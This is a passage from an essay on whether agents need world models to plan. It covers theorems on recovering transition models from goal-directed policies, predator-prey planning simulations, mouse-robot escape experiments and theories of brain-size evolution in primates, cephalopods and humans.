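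The theorem is so general that the model can be trivial. A doorstop counts as a good regulator, with a single unchanging belief that everything is within limits. A detective who rules out suspects one by one has a more substantial model. Virgo and colleagues place many of the simple robots studied by Brooks's successors somewhere in between. They also stress that the model belongs to the observer's interpretation as much as to the agent. So their theorem doesn't really contradict Brooks. It does suggest that closed-loop regulation, even when the agent has a body to maintain, doesn't require a model that could support planning.

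### Reading a model off an agent's choices

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) start from a stronger demand, that the agent can achieve many different goals. They describe the world as a controlled Markov process, with a set of states, a set of actions and the true transition probabilities P, which a world model has to approximate. The process has no built-in rewards, the number of states is finite, and the probabilities never change. The agent can see which state it is in, can get from any state to any other, and has at least two actions to choose from.

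A simple goal is to reach some state now, at the next step or eventually. A goal may require the agent to achieve several simple goals in order, and the number of simple goals in the sequence is its depth, n. "Get to the ridge, then the water, then the salt" has a depth of 3. A goal can also offer alternatives, such as "either the water or the salt", and its depth is then the depth of the longest alternative.

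The agent can fall short of the best possible policy by at most a fraction δ, called its failure rate. If the best policy would achieve a goal 80 per cent of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must achieve it at least 72 per cent of the time. The agent must meet this standard for every goal up to depth n.

Theorem 1 states that anyone who can query such an agent's policy can work out an estimate P̂ of each transition probability, with an error of at most

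|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

Suppose a goat's attempt to climb a loose slope succeeds half the time, so P = 0.5, and let δ = 0.1. For goals of depth 51, the bound is √(0.5/45), or about 0.11, so the estimate must lie between roughly 0.39 and 0.61. At depth 501 the bound shrinks to about 0.03. At depth 3 it is 0.53, which is useless, because guessing 0.5 without looking at the policy is never off by more than 0.5. Depth can also make up for a lack of skill. If an agent reaches only a tenth of the best possible success rate at depth 501, we can still estimate P to within 0.1.

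The proof makes the agent bet on the results of its own actions. Suppose the goat has a 0.3 probability of succeeding each time it tries to climb a slope, and its goal can be met in either of two ways. It can step left, then attempt the climb ten times and succeed at most k times, or it can step right, then make the ten attempts and succeed more than k times. After it chooses, the goat can't change its chance of success on the slope, so it should pick the more likely alternative.

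| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k successes | Better first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 | Right |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Right |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | Right |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | Left |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Left |

A perfect agent switches from right to left at k = 3, and three out of ten is 0.3, the probability of a successful climb. A less reliable agent may switch in the wrong place. With δ = 0.5, it can choose the worse alternative only if that is at least half as likely as the better one, so it must switch at 2, 3 or 4.

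More attempts give a finer estimate. Each attempt adds two sub-goals, one to return to the slope and climb, and one to get the required result. The first step adds one more, so 25 attempts make a goal of depth 51. The goat never has to carry out the attempts, since the procedure uses only its first step for each value of k. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and result recovers the whole transition model. The procedure doesn't depend on how the agent works inside or how it learned. The proof uses only a small fraction of the goals the theorem covers.

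### When the next step is all that matters

Richens and colleagues also prove that some agents need no such model. Their Theorem 2 concerns an agent that is perfect at goals it must achieve with its next move. This agent has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. If stepping left reaches grass with probability 0.9 and stepping right with 0.8, it steps left, and it does the same if the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.1. The proof uses the extreme case in which every action has the same effects. Any choice is then perfect, whatever the probabilities, so nothing about them can be inferred from the agent's choices.

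Neither theorem covers a single goal that the agent can reach "eventually", which has too few steps for Theorem 1 and is too far off for Theorem 2. The theorems also don't show how well the procedure works on an agent that violates their assumptions. Richens and colleagues tested this in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action could lead to at most five different states. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random wandering, with ten agents for each amount, and applied a simplified version of the procedure to them.

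Every agent failed completely on some goals, so Theorem 1 gave no guarantee for any of them, but the procedure still worked. With goals of up to depth 10, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.171 for the agents with the least training and 0.066 for those with the most. With goals of up to depth 100, these errors fell to 0.156 and 0.032, and deeper goals reduced them very little further. Agents that could handle deeper goals gave better models, at about the rate the theorem would predict.

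However, these agents were designed to learn a transition model by exploring and to plan with it, though the procedure used only their choices. The experiment is good evidence that the method can recover a model that exists. Recovering one from an agent that was not designed to have one would have been more surprising.

### Agents that gamble or cannot see

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended Theorem 1 to agents that act partly at random. The extension requires a failure rate below one half, because an agent that knew nothing about the slope could achieve at least half of the best possible success rate by tossing a coin to choose between the two alternatives. The chances of the alternatives add up to 1, so this agent would succeed half the time on average.

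Cifuentes also dropped the requirement that the agent can see which state it is in, and found that a good enough policy still contains the transition probabilities even if every state looks the same to the agent. The agent can't tell when it has reached the slope, and might achieve its goal without ever finding out. But if it wanders at random for long enough, it will get there and attempt the climb by accident, as many times as the goal requires. Only the first step takes skill, and choosing it well requires knowing the odds.

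The result depends on defining goals by the true state of the world. If the goals concern only what the agent observes, and every state looks the same, all policies do equally well and the agent needs no model. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for slowness might also make the result false, because moving at random would no longer be the best policy.

Another of Cifuentes's results makes the theorem more relevant to animals, because it uses much simpler goals, each with only two ways to succeed. Suppose the goat can bet either on one successful climb or on several failures in a row. If its chance of success is 0.3, three failures in a row are more likely (0.34) than one success, but four are less likely (0.24). If the goat always bets correctly, we can infer from these two choices alone that the probability of success lies between 0.28 and 0.32. The goals have a depth of only 9. In general, the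 error for such goals shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, which is faster than in Theorem 1.

### Which ingredients do the work

Of the four ingredients of embodiment, delayed consequences are the closest to what these proofs depend on, but the length of the delay does not matter. The goal "reach water eventually" has a depth of 1 whether the walk takes a minute or a day, and if slowness is not penalized, a goat that wandered at random would achieve it perfectly. The model becomes necessary when the agent has to compare long sequences of steps with each other. Real goats die of thirst if they take too long, and an animal in a hurry seems to need more knowledge of its surroundings, but these proofs do not establish that it does.

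Richens and colleagues observe that their either-or goals amount to simple navigation tasks for a solitary animal. If an animal had to solve such tasks without repeated attempts, perhaps because of the risk of death, it would have to meet the theorem's standard and therefore need a world model. They suggest that this could remove the need for theories that trace such abilities to uncertain food supplies or complex social lives.

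The suggestion is plausible, but the proof doesn't account for death. The theorem assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which is false if a goat can die. It also counts every failure equally, so the model can miss rare dangers. If a ledge gives way once in a hundred crossings, the error bound at depth 51 with δ = 0.1 is about 0.02, so an estimate of zero would fall within it. Lethal errors would have to matter earlier, by preventing the animal from practising each task until it became a habit.

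The theorem also doesn't rule out the other explanations. It shows what an agent must contain if it is good at many-step goals, but it doesn't explain why such goals became worth achieving. If managing rivals and allies required long sequences of well-chosen steps, the theorem would apply to that too.

Cifuentes's blind agent gets no useful feedback while it acts, yet its policy still contains a model. The agent must have got its information about the world from somewhere, but the proof holds whether the source was its own experience, its ancestors' or a book. The proof also doesn't require a body or physical dynamics, so the states could be positions in a board game or files on a computer. *Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, had made a similar argument on practical grounds, that robots are neither necessary nor sufficient as a basis for AI research, and that operating systems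 and databases are real environments too.

### Having a model without using it

General planning must handle new situations as well as new goals. Theorem 1 covers only new goals, because it assumes fixed transition probabilities, which an event such as a rockfall would change. Richens and colleagues cite a proof by Richens and Everitt (2024) that an agent which can adapt to enough changes in its environment must have learned a causal model. This takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a fixed environment. Suppose the goat finds mud and midges together at the waterhole. If nothing ever changes, it can pursue any goal by knowing how often they occur together. To predict what happens when the mud dries up, it has to know which one causes the other.

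An agent can also contain a world model without consulting it. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that the term "world model" is still ambiguous, and that people apply it to video generators, simulators and even policies that contain a model only implicitly. Richens and colleagues explicitly place their theorem in this last category. It proves that the policy encodes the transition probabilities, but not that the agent uses them to plan.

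Even a goat with a memorised response for every goal in every situation would satisfy the theorem, and an observer with enough time could recover the whole world model from its choices. In practice no animal could store all these responses, because the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, according to Cifuentes. An agent with limited memory needs something more compact. A world model and a method of searching it would be enough, but learned shortcuts that involve no looking ahead might be too.

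Researchers cannot tell which of these the agent has from its choices alone. They have to examine its internal workings, as some have done with a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban, or work out when looking ahead would be worth the time and energy it takes.

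## When planning beats habit: predators, prey and the move onto land

Suppose a goat can step in any of four directions. Each extra step it plans ahead multiplies the number of possible sequences by four, so there are 4,096 sequences of six steps and about 268 million of fourteen. Looking up a habit takes no longer for a long route than for a short one, but a goat being chased may not have time to finish searching through the possible sequences.

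Many neuroscientists think that the brain has both systems and switches between them. In 2005 Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed that it relies on whichever system is less uncertain. Habits depend on past results, so they are unreliable when the animal has little experience or circumstances have just changed. Searching a model is unreliable when there are too many possibilities to explore. On this theory, the goat should plan for the first few evenings after the rockfall, then let the ridge route become a habit.

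In a stable world, planning mostly helps set up the next habit. Mugan and MacIver (2020), in *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators*, call such situations "habitizable". They argue that planning has a more lasting advantage when the thing that matters, such as a predator, keeps moving.

### The view from the shore

Malcolm MacIver, who works on robots and animal senses, thinks that this advantage became important when vertebrates moved onto land. Water scatters and absorbs light far more than air does. MacIver and Finlay calculate in *The neuroecology of the water-to-land transition* (2022) that an eye 10 millimetres across can make out a black disk 30 centimetres wide from about 7 metres away in coastal water, and from 480 metres in daylight on land. Tripling the eye's width extends the range to only 7.7 metres in water, but to 1,076 metres in air.

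Fossils show that eye sockets tripled in size around the time of the move onto land, more than 300 million years ago. The eyes also moved to the top of a flattened skull, probably so that the animal could look across the surface of the water. In lineages that later returned to the water, the sockets shrank again.

Seeing further gives an animal more time to act. Mugan and MacIver (2018), in *How sensory ecology affects the utility of planning*, describe a fish that sees two body lengths ahead and swims one body length per second, which leaves it almost no time to deliberate when a predator approaches. Fish and amphibians have a pair of giant neurons, the Mauthner cells, that trigger a fast, standard escape. Reptiles, birds and mammals lack them, perhaps because animals that see danger from far away have less need of such a reflex.

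The usual figure of a hundredfold gain in range compares air with murky water. In the clearest seawater, the larger eye can see the disk from 55 metres, so moving into air extends its range only about twentyfold. The fossils are good evidence that seeing through air was useful, but they don't show that any animal used the extra time to deliberate. Deliberating would have been worthwhile only if it led to better choices than habit did.

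### Prey on a grid

Mugan and MacIver (2020) tested this in a simulation. A prey animal starts in the middle of one edge of a 15-by-15 grid and has to reach safety in the middle of the opposite edge, at least fourteen moves away. The predator acts by reflex. Three quarters of the time it heads for the prey, or for where the prey might be when the prey is hidden, and otherwise it moves at random. On average, it moves one and a half times as fast as the prey.

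One kind of prey plans, using a complete map and an accurate model of how the predator behaves. Before each move, it picks a possible position for the predator, imagines a sequence of moves and countermoves, and notes how the sequence ends. It repeats this up to 5,000 times, concentrating on moves that have turned out well, and then chooses a step. Once the predator has moved, the prey plans again. With 5,000 imagined states, it can explore every option for about six moves ahead. It estimates what happens after that by playing out random moves.

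The other kind of prey follows habits. It has a library of complete paths on which the planning prey survived. If it can see the predator at the start, it considers only paths that worked with the predator in that position. It picks one, favoring paths that have earned more reward, and follows it to the end whatever the predator does.

The first grids contained no obstacles and represented open water. The predator could see everywhere, while the prey could see between one and five cells ahead. Longer sight improved the prey's chances and made extra planning more valuable. With a range of one cell, extra planning made no significant difference. However, the habit did about as well as the best planner at every range, because nearly all the successful paths ran along the edges of the grid.

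Mugan and MacIver then added obstacles that blocked both movement and sight, and let the prey see as far as the obstacles allowed. They measured clutter by its entropy, the measure Conant and Ashby used, applied here to whether a cell is open or contains an obstacle. An entropy of 0.5 corresponds to obstacles in only 11 per cent of the cells, not half of them.

| Clutter | Entropy | Share of cells with obstacles | Surviving paths | Planning against habit |
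|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 0–0.3 | Up to 5% | Few and similar | No significant difference |
| Medium | 0.4–0.6 | 8–15% | Many and varied | Planning does better |
| Heavy | 0.7–0.9 | 19–32% | Few and similar | No significant difference |

In light clutter, the prey has little to hide behind, so it does best to keep to the edges. Heavy clutter leaves only one or two ways through. Medium clutter offers several good routes, and the best one depends on where the predator is. Prey that planned waited behind obstacles by stepping back and forth, and sometimes drew the predator round one side before escaping round the other.

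In these surroundings, the prey also had to see far to benefit from planning. When Mugan and MacIver limited its view to between one and five cells in the grids with the most varied paths, the planner did no better than a habit-following prey with full vision. It often lost track of the predator and had to plan for every place the predator might be. The simulation suggests that planning becomes worthwhile when an animal can see far and has both open space and cover. Moving onto land could have provided this combination, but clear water alone would not have.

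### Planning at the edge of cover

Even in medium clutter, the prey doesn't need to plan all the time. Mugan and MacIver gave each cell a score called eigencentrality, which is high if the cell has many neighbours that are themselves well connected. A cell in the middle of a clearing scores high, and one in a narrow passage scores low. They then built a hybrid prey that followed a habit in poorly connected places and planned when moving into or through well-connected ones.

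In grids with distinct clusters of open and closed space, the hybrid's survival rate did not differ significantly from the full-time planner's. This suggests that animals could get most of the benefit of planning without planning all the time, though it does not prove that the two did equally well. It also fits the theory that the brain switches between habit and planning according to uncertainty, since the prey faces more uncertainty when it steps into the open. Rats pause and look around at maze junctions, where connectivity also changes sharply.

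To compare the grids with real habitats, Mugan and MacIver used a measure from ecology called lacunarity, which describes how uneven the gaps in a landscape are. It is calculated by sliding a box of width r across a map and counting the obstacles inside it, S, at each position:

Λ(r) = Var(S) / E[S]² + 1

If every box contains two obstacles, the variance is zero and the lacunarity is 1. If half the boxes contain four and the rest contain none, the mean is still 2 but the variance is 4, so the lacunarity is 2. Lacunarity is high for seagrass in small patches, low for coral reefs, and in between for most land habitats. The grids where planning did best resembled savanna, with clumps of cover separated by open ground. A sample from the Okavango Delta in Botswana, which resembles the places where early human ancestors lived, fell in the same range.

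Planning beat habit in the grids that matched land habitats, but not in those that matched coastal water or reefs. This contrast is not clear-cut, partly because a difference was easiest to detect in the land group, which had 139 entries, against 70 for coastal water and 42 for reefs. The entries total 251, although there were only 200 cluttered grids, because some grids matched more than one kind of habitat. The result for coastal water was also close to the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.07).

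The simulation also understates the change in eyesight it is meant to represent. Mugan and MacIver acknowledge that a 15-by-15 grid allows visual range to grow at most fifteenfold. The 250,000 trials with obstacles already took about two hours of computing time each.

### What the fixed paths leave out

The planning prey has two large advantages that real animals lack, a perfect map and a perfect understanding of its predator. Mugan and MacIver chose these to study planning without making arbitrary assumptions about how the prey learned its model. They see the planner's performance as an upper limit for animals. A real animal with a faulty map might plan carefully and still run into a dead end.

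A more serious problem is that the habit is a weak comparison. Prey acting on habit look at the predator once, at the start, then ignore it and will walk straight into it if their path leads there. The planner takes the predator's latest known position into account before every move. It therefore uses feedback as well as looking ahead, and either could explain why it did better than the habit in medium clutter. Real habits can use feedback too. A rabbit might learn to run behind the nearest bush whenever it sees a fox, without considering where this will lead.

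The prey also learns the habit badly. It updates a path's average reward when the path leads to safety, but not when the path gets it killed. The prey therefore cannot distinguish a path that usually works from one that worked by luck.

Two more kinds of prey would help separate planning from feedback. One would make a plan at the start and follow it regardless of what the predator did. The other would use a learned policy to react to the predator at every step, without looking ahead.

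A reactive policy could do very well. The prey and the predator can each be in at most 225 cells, which makes about 50,000 combinations. While the predator is in view, the best move depends only on this combination, so a perfect table of responses would do at least as well as any planner, and might well beat one that can fully explore only six moves. When the predator is out of sight, the prey would also need to remember where it went.

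But prey cannot learn the table by practice if the terrain is new or mistakes are deadly. Mugan and MacIver's simulation tests neither situation. The simulated prey knows the terrain, and after being killed it starts again with its library of paths intact, whereas death would end a real animal's learning.

Evolution could also supply reactive rules, since many generations of prey can die while the rules improve. Mugan and MacIver described one for open grids in 2018. The prey goes to the furthest wall if it sees the predator and to the nearest wall if it doesn't, then follows the wall to the goal. They expected this rule to do about as well as planning and said they planned to test it. The fixed paths in the later study don't test it, because they don't respond to the predator after the start. A rule such as "keep a bush between yourself and the predator" might be harder for planning to beat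 in medium clutter.

The simulation helps to separate physical dynamics from other aspects of embodiment. Its grid has no momentum, friction or gravity, so the planner's advantage cannot depend on them. The advantage comes from the way the prey's moves change what it and the predator can see, and from the way each choice affects which escapes remain open later.

### Mice against a robot

Lai, Espinosa and colleagues (2024) built a real version of this contest, described in *A robot-rodent interaction arena with adjustable spatial complexity*. Their six-sided arena is 2.34 metres across, with a floor of 331 magnetic cells that hold movable obstacles. A thirsty mouse enters on one side and has to reach water on the other. A robot chases the mouse on sight, searches hidden areas when it loses it, and fires two blasts of air if it gets within 32 centimetres of it. White noise covers the sound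 of the robot. Without the air blasts, mice sometimes climbed onto the moving robot and stayed there.

Eight mice learned to cross an arena with medium clutter, first without the robot and then with it. The researchers later removed the robot.

| Average behaviour in the cluttered arena | With the robot | After its removal |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct routes per mouse | 4 | 1 |
| Length of route | 420 cm | 340 cm |
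| Speed while moving | 68 cm/s | 115 cm/s |
| Pauses near the entrance, per crossing | 2.8 | 1.2 |

In an arena without obstacles, two other mice responded to the robot by running quickly along the walls. This matches the simulations, which predicted stereotyped routes in the open and varied routes among obstacles. However, mice that reacted without planning would also take more varied routes if the robot kept appearing in different places.

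Some of the behaviour looked more deliberate. All eight mice did what Lai and colleagues call baiting and peeking. In baiting, a mouse showed itself to the robot, retreated to the entrance and waited until the robot had come close, then ran past it along the opposite wall. In peeking, a mouse hid its body behind an obstacle and looked out at the robot before choosing another route.

Lai and colleagues suspect that the mice were predicting the robot's movements, but they also give a simpler explanation for baiting. A mouse might meet the robot, freeze in fear and flee when the robot loomed, without intending to lure it. The researchers picked the examples by hand, so it is hard to know how often the same movements occurred by chance or failed to help. The simulated predator was also faster than its prey, whereas the robot was only about a third as fast as the mice, so a mouse could react late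 and still escape.

A standard tree search could match the mice in simulation, but the researchers' computer could not run it in the time a mouse has to decide. *Achieving mouse-level strategic evasion performance using real-time computational planning* (Espinosa, Wink and colleagues, 2022) used results from two mice, which avoided the air blasts on 86 per cent of 230 crossings. To do as well, the search had to sample 175,000 branches before each move, which would have taken the computer about 20 seconds. A mouse covers the 11 centimetres between neighbouring cells in about 150 milliseconds, in which the computer could sample about 1,000 branches with time to spare.

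A more selective planner needed only about 100 branches. It used eigencentrality to find places on the border between open and closed space, and considered only routes between those places. Espinosa and colleagues ran both programs against the real robot for 100 crossings each, and only the selective planner survived about as often as the mice. This is a practical way a brain could search a small number of routes without missing the good ones. The result shows that planning can be fast enough to match the mice's success, but not that the mice planned, and the program started with a map and a model of the robot.

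In *Of Mice and Machines*, Han, Espinosa and colleagues (2025) used rewards to train programs in a simulated copy of the arena. Their main program combined learned values with a learned world model and looked only three steps ahead, or three quarters of a second. It reached the goal on about 80 per cent of attempts, compared with 86 per cent for the mice. A program evidently does not need deep search to come close to the mice's success rate, at least after long training in a single arena. They also trained two model-free programs, which ended up taking similarly direct routes, but did not give success rates for them, so it is still unclear how well an animal could do by reacting alone.

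The main program succeeded, but it behaved differently from the mice. It took about 7 steps to cross, while the mice took 14. It never waited near the entrance, as mice did on about 28 per cent of crossings, and it visited 21 per cent of the arena, compared with 77 per cent for the mice. It also needed several air blasts to learn to avoid the robot, while the mice needed only one. Han and colleagues suggest that the program lacked caution because it could always start again.

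They then multiplied the penalty for an air blast by 200 during training. The program took more varied routes and stayed closer to the walls, but it still rarely waited. When they also penalised situations in which different actions had widely differing values, it waited on about 32 per cent of crossings and took about 14 steps. Its training was unstable, so this is only a first demonstration. The penalties made the program more careful, but it still looked only three steps ahead.

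*Innate heuristics and fast learning support escape route selection in mice* describes an experiment that comes closer to testing what mice do in a place where they have had little practice. Researchers let mice explore a raised arena for about ten minutes, then frightened them with a threatening sight and sound. The direct path to shelter was a dead end, but two side paths were open. In 61 trials, the 12 mice took a side path 82 per cent of the time. They had learned about the paths by exploring, before the first threat. This is good evidence that they used knowledge of the layout, but they may not have imagined each route to its end. They seemed to choose a path by its length and its angle to the shelter, so they could have been applying a simple rule to a mental map.

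### Lizards, groupers, octopuses and whales

Clear air and patchy cover may not be enough to produce planning. Reptiles have lived on land for as long as the ancestors of birds and mammals have, and many see well. There is evidence that some have mental maps, but less evidence that they plan. Mugan and MacIver consider three explanations. Researchers may not have looked hard enough, or reptiles may be too close to the ground to see over grass and shrubs. The third explanation, which they find more promising, is that planning demands too much of a cold-blooded animal's brain. Among animals heavier than a kilogram, birds and mammals have brains 10 to 40 times larger relative to their bodies than cold-blooded animals do, and warmth makes those brains faster.

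That explanation is reasonable, but it changes the hypothesis. Moving onto land would then have created an opportunity that most vertebrates could not use until much later, when some evolved warm bodies and large brains. And if any of three explanations can account for a reptile that doesn't plan, reptiles are a weak test of the hypothesis.

Although their results give little reason to expect planning on a coral reef, Mugan and MacIver mention groupers that hunt with moray eels, and the hunting behaviour of triggerfish, as rare exceptions to the simple reactions usually seen underwater. Cooperative hunting may rely on learned signals instead of planning. If it does involve planning, the simulation could not have shown why, because it contains only one prey fleeing one predator.

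Octopuses never had ancestors on land, and water limits how far they can see. Nobody had measured their planning abilities when Mugan and MacIver wrote, but octopuses behave in unusually complex ways and have relatives with extremely sharp eyesight. Mugan and MacIver suggest that camouflage might create a similar need for planning at close range, because an octopus that moves may become visible to a predator unless it changes the pattern on its skin. They make a related argument about jumping spiders, which have much sharper sight than most invertebrates and show signs of planning as they stalk other spiders. If these animals plan, sharp vision and changing visibility may matter more than the hundredfold increase in visual range.

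Whales and dolphins are less of a difficulty, because their ancestors lived on land and may have passed on an ability to plan. Many of them also use echolocation, which works over much longer distances in water than sight does. MacIver and Finlay add that some hunt by surrounding fish with temporary barriers of bubbles, mud or their own bodies. So planning may remain useful in the sea even if it did not begin there.

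Mugan and MacIver think planning in mammals probably first evolved in slower, more stable situations than pursuit, such as finding a way past a predator's den to an insect nest by smell. Early mammals could have planned such a route when they entered new territory, then turned it into a habit. On this view, chases across open country came later, and favoured animals that could plan again before the first plan was finished.

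## Other pressures that could have produced planning

The early mammal in Mugan and MacIver's example is looking for food as well as avoiding a predator. Other researchers think the main problem was finding food, moving through trees, or living with clever companions. Their accounts mostly concern primates, and each relies on a different mix of the ingredients of embodiment.

### Branches, fruit and companions

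In 1995 Daniel Povinelli and John Cant proposed that the important pressure was having to move a heavy body through the treetops. A small monkey can run along a branch much as it would along the ground. An ape the size of an orangutan bends the branch it climbs onto, so each move changes which supports it can reach next, and a fall can kill it. Povinelli and Cant argued that the large ancestor of the great apes could not rely on a fixed set of movements and had to consider what its own body would do to the branches.

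Their account depends more on physical dynamics than any of the others, but they were mainly trying to explain how apes came to have a concept of themselves. An ape can also test a branch with one hand before letting go of the previous one, so feedback and a short-range forward model might be enough for climbing.

Cisek also thinks that living in trees favoured better choices, mainly because a wrong choice could mean a risky trip for little food, rather than because branches bend. An animal should therefore travel to another branch or tree only when the food is likely to be worth the risk. Early mammals ran around and sniffed for food, whereas monkeys and apes can judge a fruit's value from a distance and then look at another.

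Foraging for fruit could also have favoured planning. *The Early Chimp Gets The Fig* (Yong, 2014) reports that a rainforest animal may have to walk for miles to find the one tree in 500 with ripe fruit, and that the tree may bear it for only a few weeks. An animal that remembers where the trees are and when they ripen can set off towards food it can't yet see. Such foraging involves delayed consequences. It also involves feedback, since a tree the animal emptied yesterday will have no fruit today.

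According to the social brain hypothesis, associated with Robin Dunbar, primates evolved large brains to cope with life in complex groups. A low-ranking monkey that wants to displace a stronger rival might groom a possible ally for weeks before the ally helps it in a fight, and it could be badly hurt if it challenges the rival too early. The monkey has to deal with feedback, delay and dangerous errors, but little of the difficulty comes from friction or gravity.

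### Diet or group size

Dunbar supported his idea in 1992 with data on 38 primate genera. He calculated the ratio of the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, to the rest of the brain. The ratio was higher in primates that lived in larger groups but was unrelated to the share of fruit in their diet.

*Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size*, Alex DeCasien's account of how a larger comparison came about, describes two later studies with conflicting results. One found the biggest brains in monogamous primates, and the other found them in species in which several males and females mate with each other. Both results were presented as support for the social brain hypothesis, but the studies had sampled different species.

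*Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality* (DeCasien, Williams and Higham, 2017) compared more than 140 species, controlling for body size and how closely the species were related. Fruit-eaters had larger brains than leaf-eaters, while group size, social system and mating system did not predict brain size. One explanation is that fruit is harder to find than leaves and often has to be extracted from a protective skin. Another is that fruit provides more energy, which helps to fuel a large brain whether or not the animal uses that brain to find fruit.

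*Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution* (Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues, 2022) objected to the usual statistical method because it assumes that species adapt to a new way of life instantly. The study instead estimated the speed of adaptation, using 128 species, and found that both diet and social life mattered. Its best model explained 31 per cent of the variation in brain size that remained after accounting for body size. Body size alone explains about 80 per cent, so diet and social life together accounted for roughly 6 per cent of the total. Eating leaves was associated with smaller brains, perhaps because leaves take a lot of energy to digest. On that reading, the link with diet reflects which animals have enough energy to support a large brain, and implies little about which ones need to plan.

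The evidence from individual brain regions is also mixed. *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions* tested 11 social and ecological variables against the size of two regions involved in controlling behaviour. Both regions were larger in primates that travelled further each day. Population density, a rough measure of social demands, had about as large an effect as travel on one region, the frontal pole, but no significant effect on the other.

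Sociality looks less necessary outside primates. Octopuses, squid and cuttlefish mostly live alone, die after breeding once and sometimes eat each other. Basava, Bendixen and colleagues (2026) compared 79 species in *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods*. They found larger brains in species living in shallower water and on the seafloor, but no link with measures of social life. They had predicted this from a model in which solitary animals evolve larger brains if learning alone brings in enough extra food. They also note that studies of other animal groups disagree, and that a recent meta-analysis found a positive relationship between sociality and cognition overall.

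### Why brain size is a poor measure of planning

These comparisons would be stronger evidence about planning if animals with larger brains reliably planned better. Basava and colleagues cite a study of mammals and birds in which performance on tests of self-control rose with absolute brain size but was not strongly linked to brain size relative to body size. DeCasien, Williams and Higham studied relative brain size, as did Grabowski and colleagues. Self-control is also not the same as planning, though a planner often needs it to turn away from food it can see.

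The measures of social life are also crude. *Problems with using comparative analyses of avian brain size to test hypotheses* points out that they may miss the information an animal has to handle. A bird in a flock of thousands may keep track of none of the others, while a bird in a group of ten may know every member.

Even a reliable correlation between group size and brain size does not show which caused the other. Large groups might favour larger brains, or species that evolved larger brains for other reasons might then be able to live in large groups. Shultz and Dunbar (2022), in *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, found that most social and ecological traits of primates vary together closely enough to form a single component. When they combined 44 published analyses, they also found that sociality and cognition were associated with absolute brain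 volume and neocortex size, whereas diet was associated with relative brain size. Some of the dispute therefore comes from researchers using different brain measures.

### A model that grows a human brain

González-Forero and Gardner (2018), in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, tried to get beyond correlations by calculating what brain size would evolve under different conditions. In their model, females divide their energy at each age between growing brain tissue, reproductive tissue and the rest of the body. Brain tissue takes about ten times as much energy per kilogram to maintain as ordinary body tissue, but it holds skills that bring in more energy.

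The females in the model use their skills on four kinds of challenge: ecological (alone against nature), cooperative (with a partner against nature), competition between individuals, and competition between groups (with a partner against another pair). González-Forero and Gardner ran the model with many mixtures of these challenges to find the one that best reproduced the brain and body of a modern woman. That mixture had 60 per cent ecological challenges, 30 per cent cooperative ones, 10 per cent competition between groups and no competition between individuals.

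These percentages describe how often each challenge occurs, not how much it contributed to human brain size. In the best-fitting scenario, only the ecological challenges make the brain larger. Cooperation makes it smaller, because an individual can rely on her partner's skills and spend less energy on her own. Competition between groups also makes it smaller. Competition between individuals can start an arms race, but this either produces bodies that are too small or makes food so hard to win that growing a brain is no longer worthwhile.

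Ecological challenges alone are not enough for human-sized brains to evolve. Someone who already has many skills must also still gain a fair amount from learning another. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that culture could sustain these gains, since a skilled person can keep learning from what others know.

In *Sizing up human brain evolution*, the anthropologist Richard McElreath (2018) welcomed the method but pointed out that the model contains no cultural dynamics, so the link with culture is speculative. Some of its predictions are also sensitive to details such as how skill turns into reproductive success. Because the model was built to explain human brains, it has no clear bearing on intelligence in other species.

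The fit is less impressive than it appears. Three adjustable numbers set the mixture of challenges, and the researchers chose them to match two measurements, adult brain and body size. The model also reproduces much of the timing of human childhood and adolescence, but the researchers had adjusted several other values by hand to fit human growth.

González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, revised this explanation using a later version of the model that followed the evolution of the brain step by step. In this version, selection favours a greater number of mature ovarian follicles, which determine fertility, but never directly favours a larger brain. When the ecology is challenging and learning continues to bring benefits, genetic changes that increase the number of follicles also tend to enlarge the brain as a by-product. The larger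 brain is still useful because its skills supply energy.

González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025), in *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, acknowledge that this result follows from the model's assumptions. The chance of survival is constant and fertility depends directly only on follicles, so brain size cannot directly affect either. They also compared the model with fossils. In the model, *Homo heidelbergensis* reaches its full brain size much too early, and the brain size of *Homo habilis* swings between 400 and almost 1,000 grams before settling.

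The model's constant chance of survival matters most for the question of embodiment. A female in this model can't die of a bad decision, so the model can't show whether deadly errors favoured larger brains. Its "ecological" challenges consist only of a level of difficulty and an amount of skill, without terrain, momentum or gravity. At most, the model supports solving problems alone, rather than with or against others, as an explanation for larger brains, and it doesn't specify whether the solutions involve planning.

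### Spiders that choose a path from above

Behaviour provides more direct evidence. *Portia*, a genus of jumping spiders that hunt other spiders, often takes an indirect path to its prey. *Arthropod Intelligence?* describes an experiment in which a spider on a tower could see two displays, one with lures made from prey spiders and one with dead leaves. A separate raised path led to each display. Water surrounded the platform, and *Portia* avoids getting wet, so the spider had to climb down and walk away from the lures before it could approach them.

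*Humans, fish, spiders and bees inherited working memory and attention* reports a similar test of 15 spider-eating species, in which the spiders could no longer see or smell the prey once they had climbed down. Most still took the correct path, and every species did better than chance.

The spider may trace the path with its eyes, remember where the path starts and head there. This would be simpler than mentally rehearsing the whole journey. The spiders seemed intent on the start of the correct path as they came down, and after that they only had to follow it. Even so, the spider chooses a path by where it leads before taking a step along it, which is a small amount of planning. It does so with a tiny brain and without living in large social groups.

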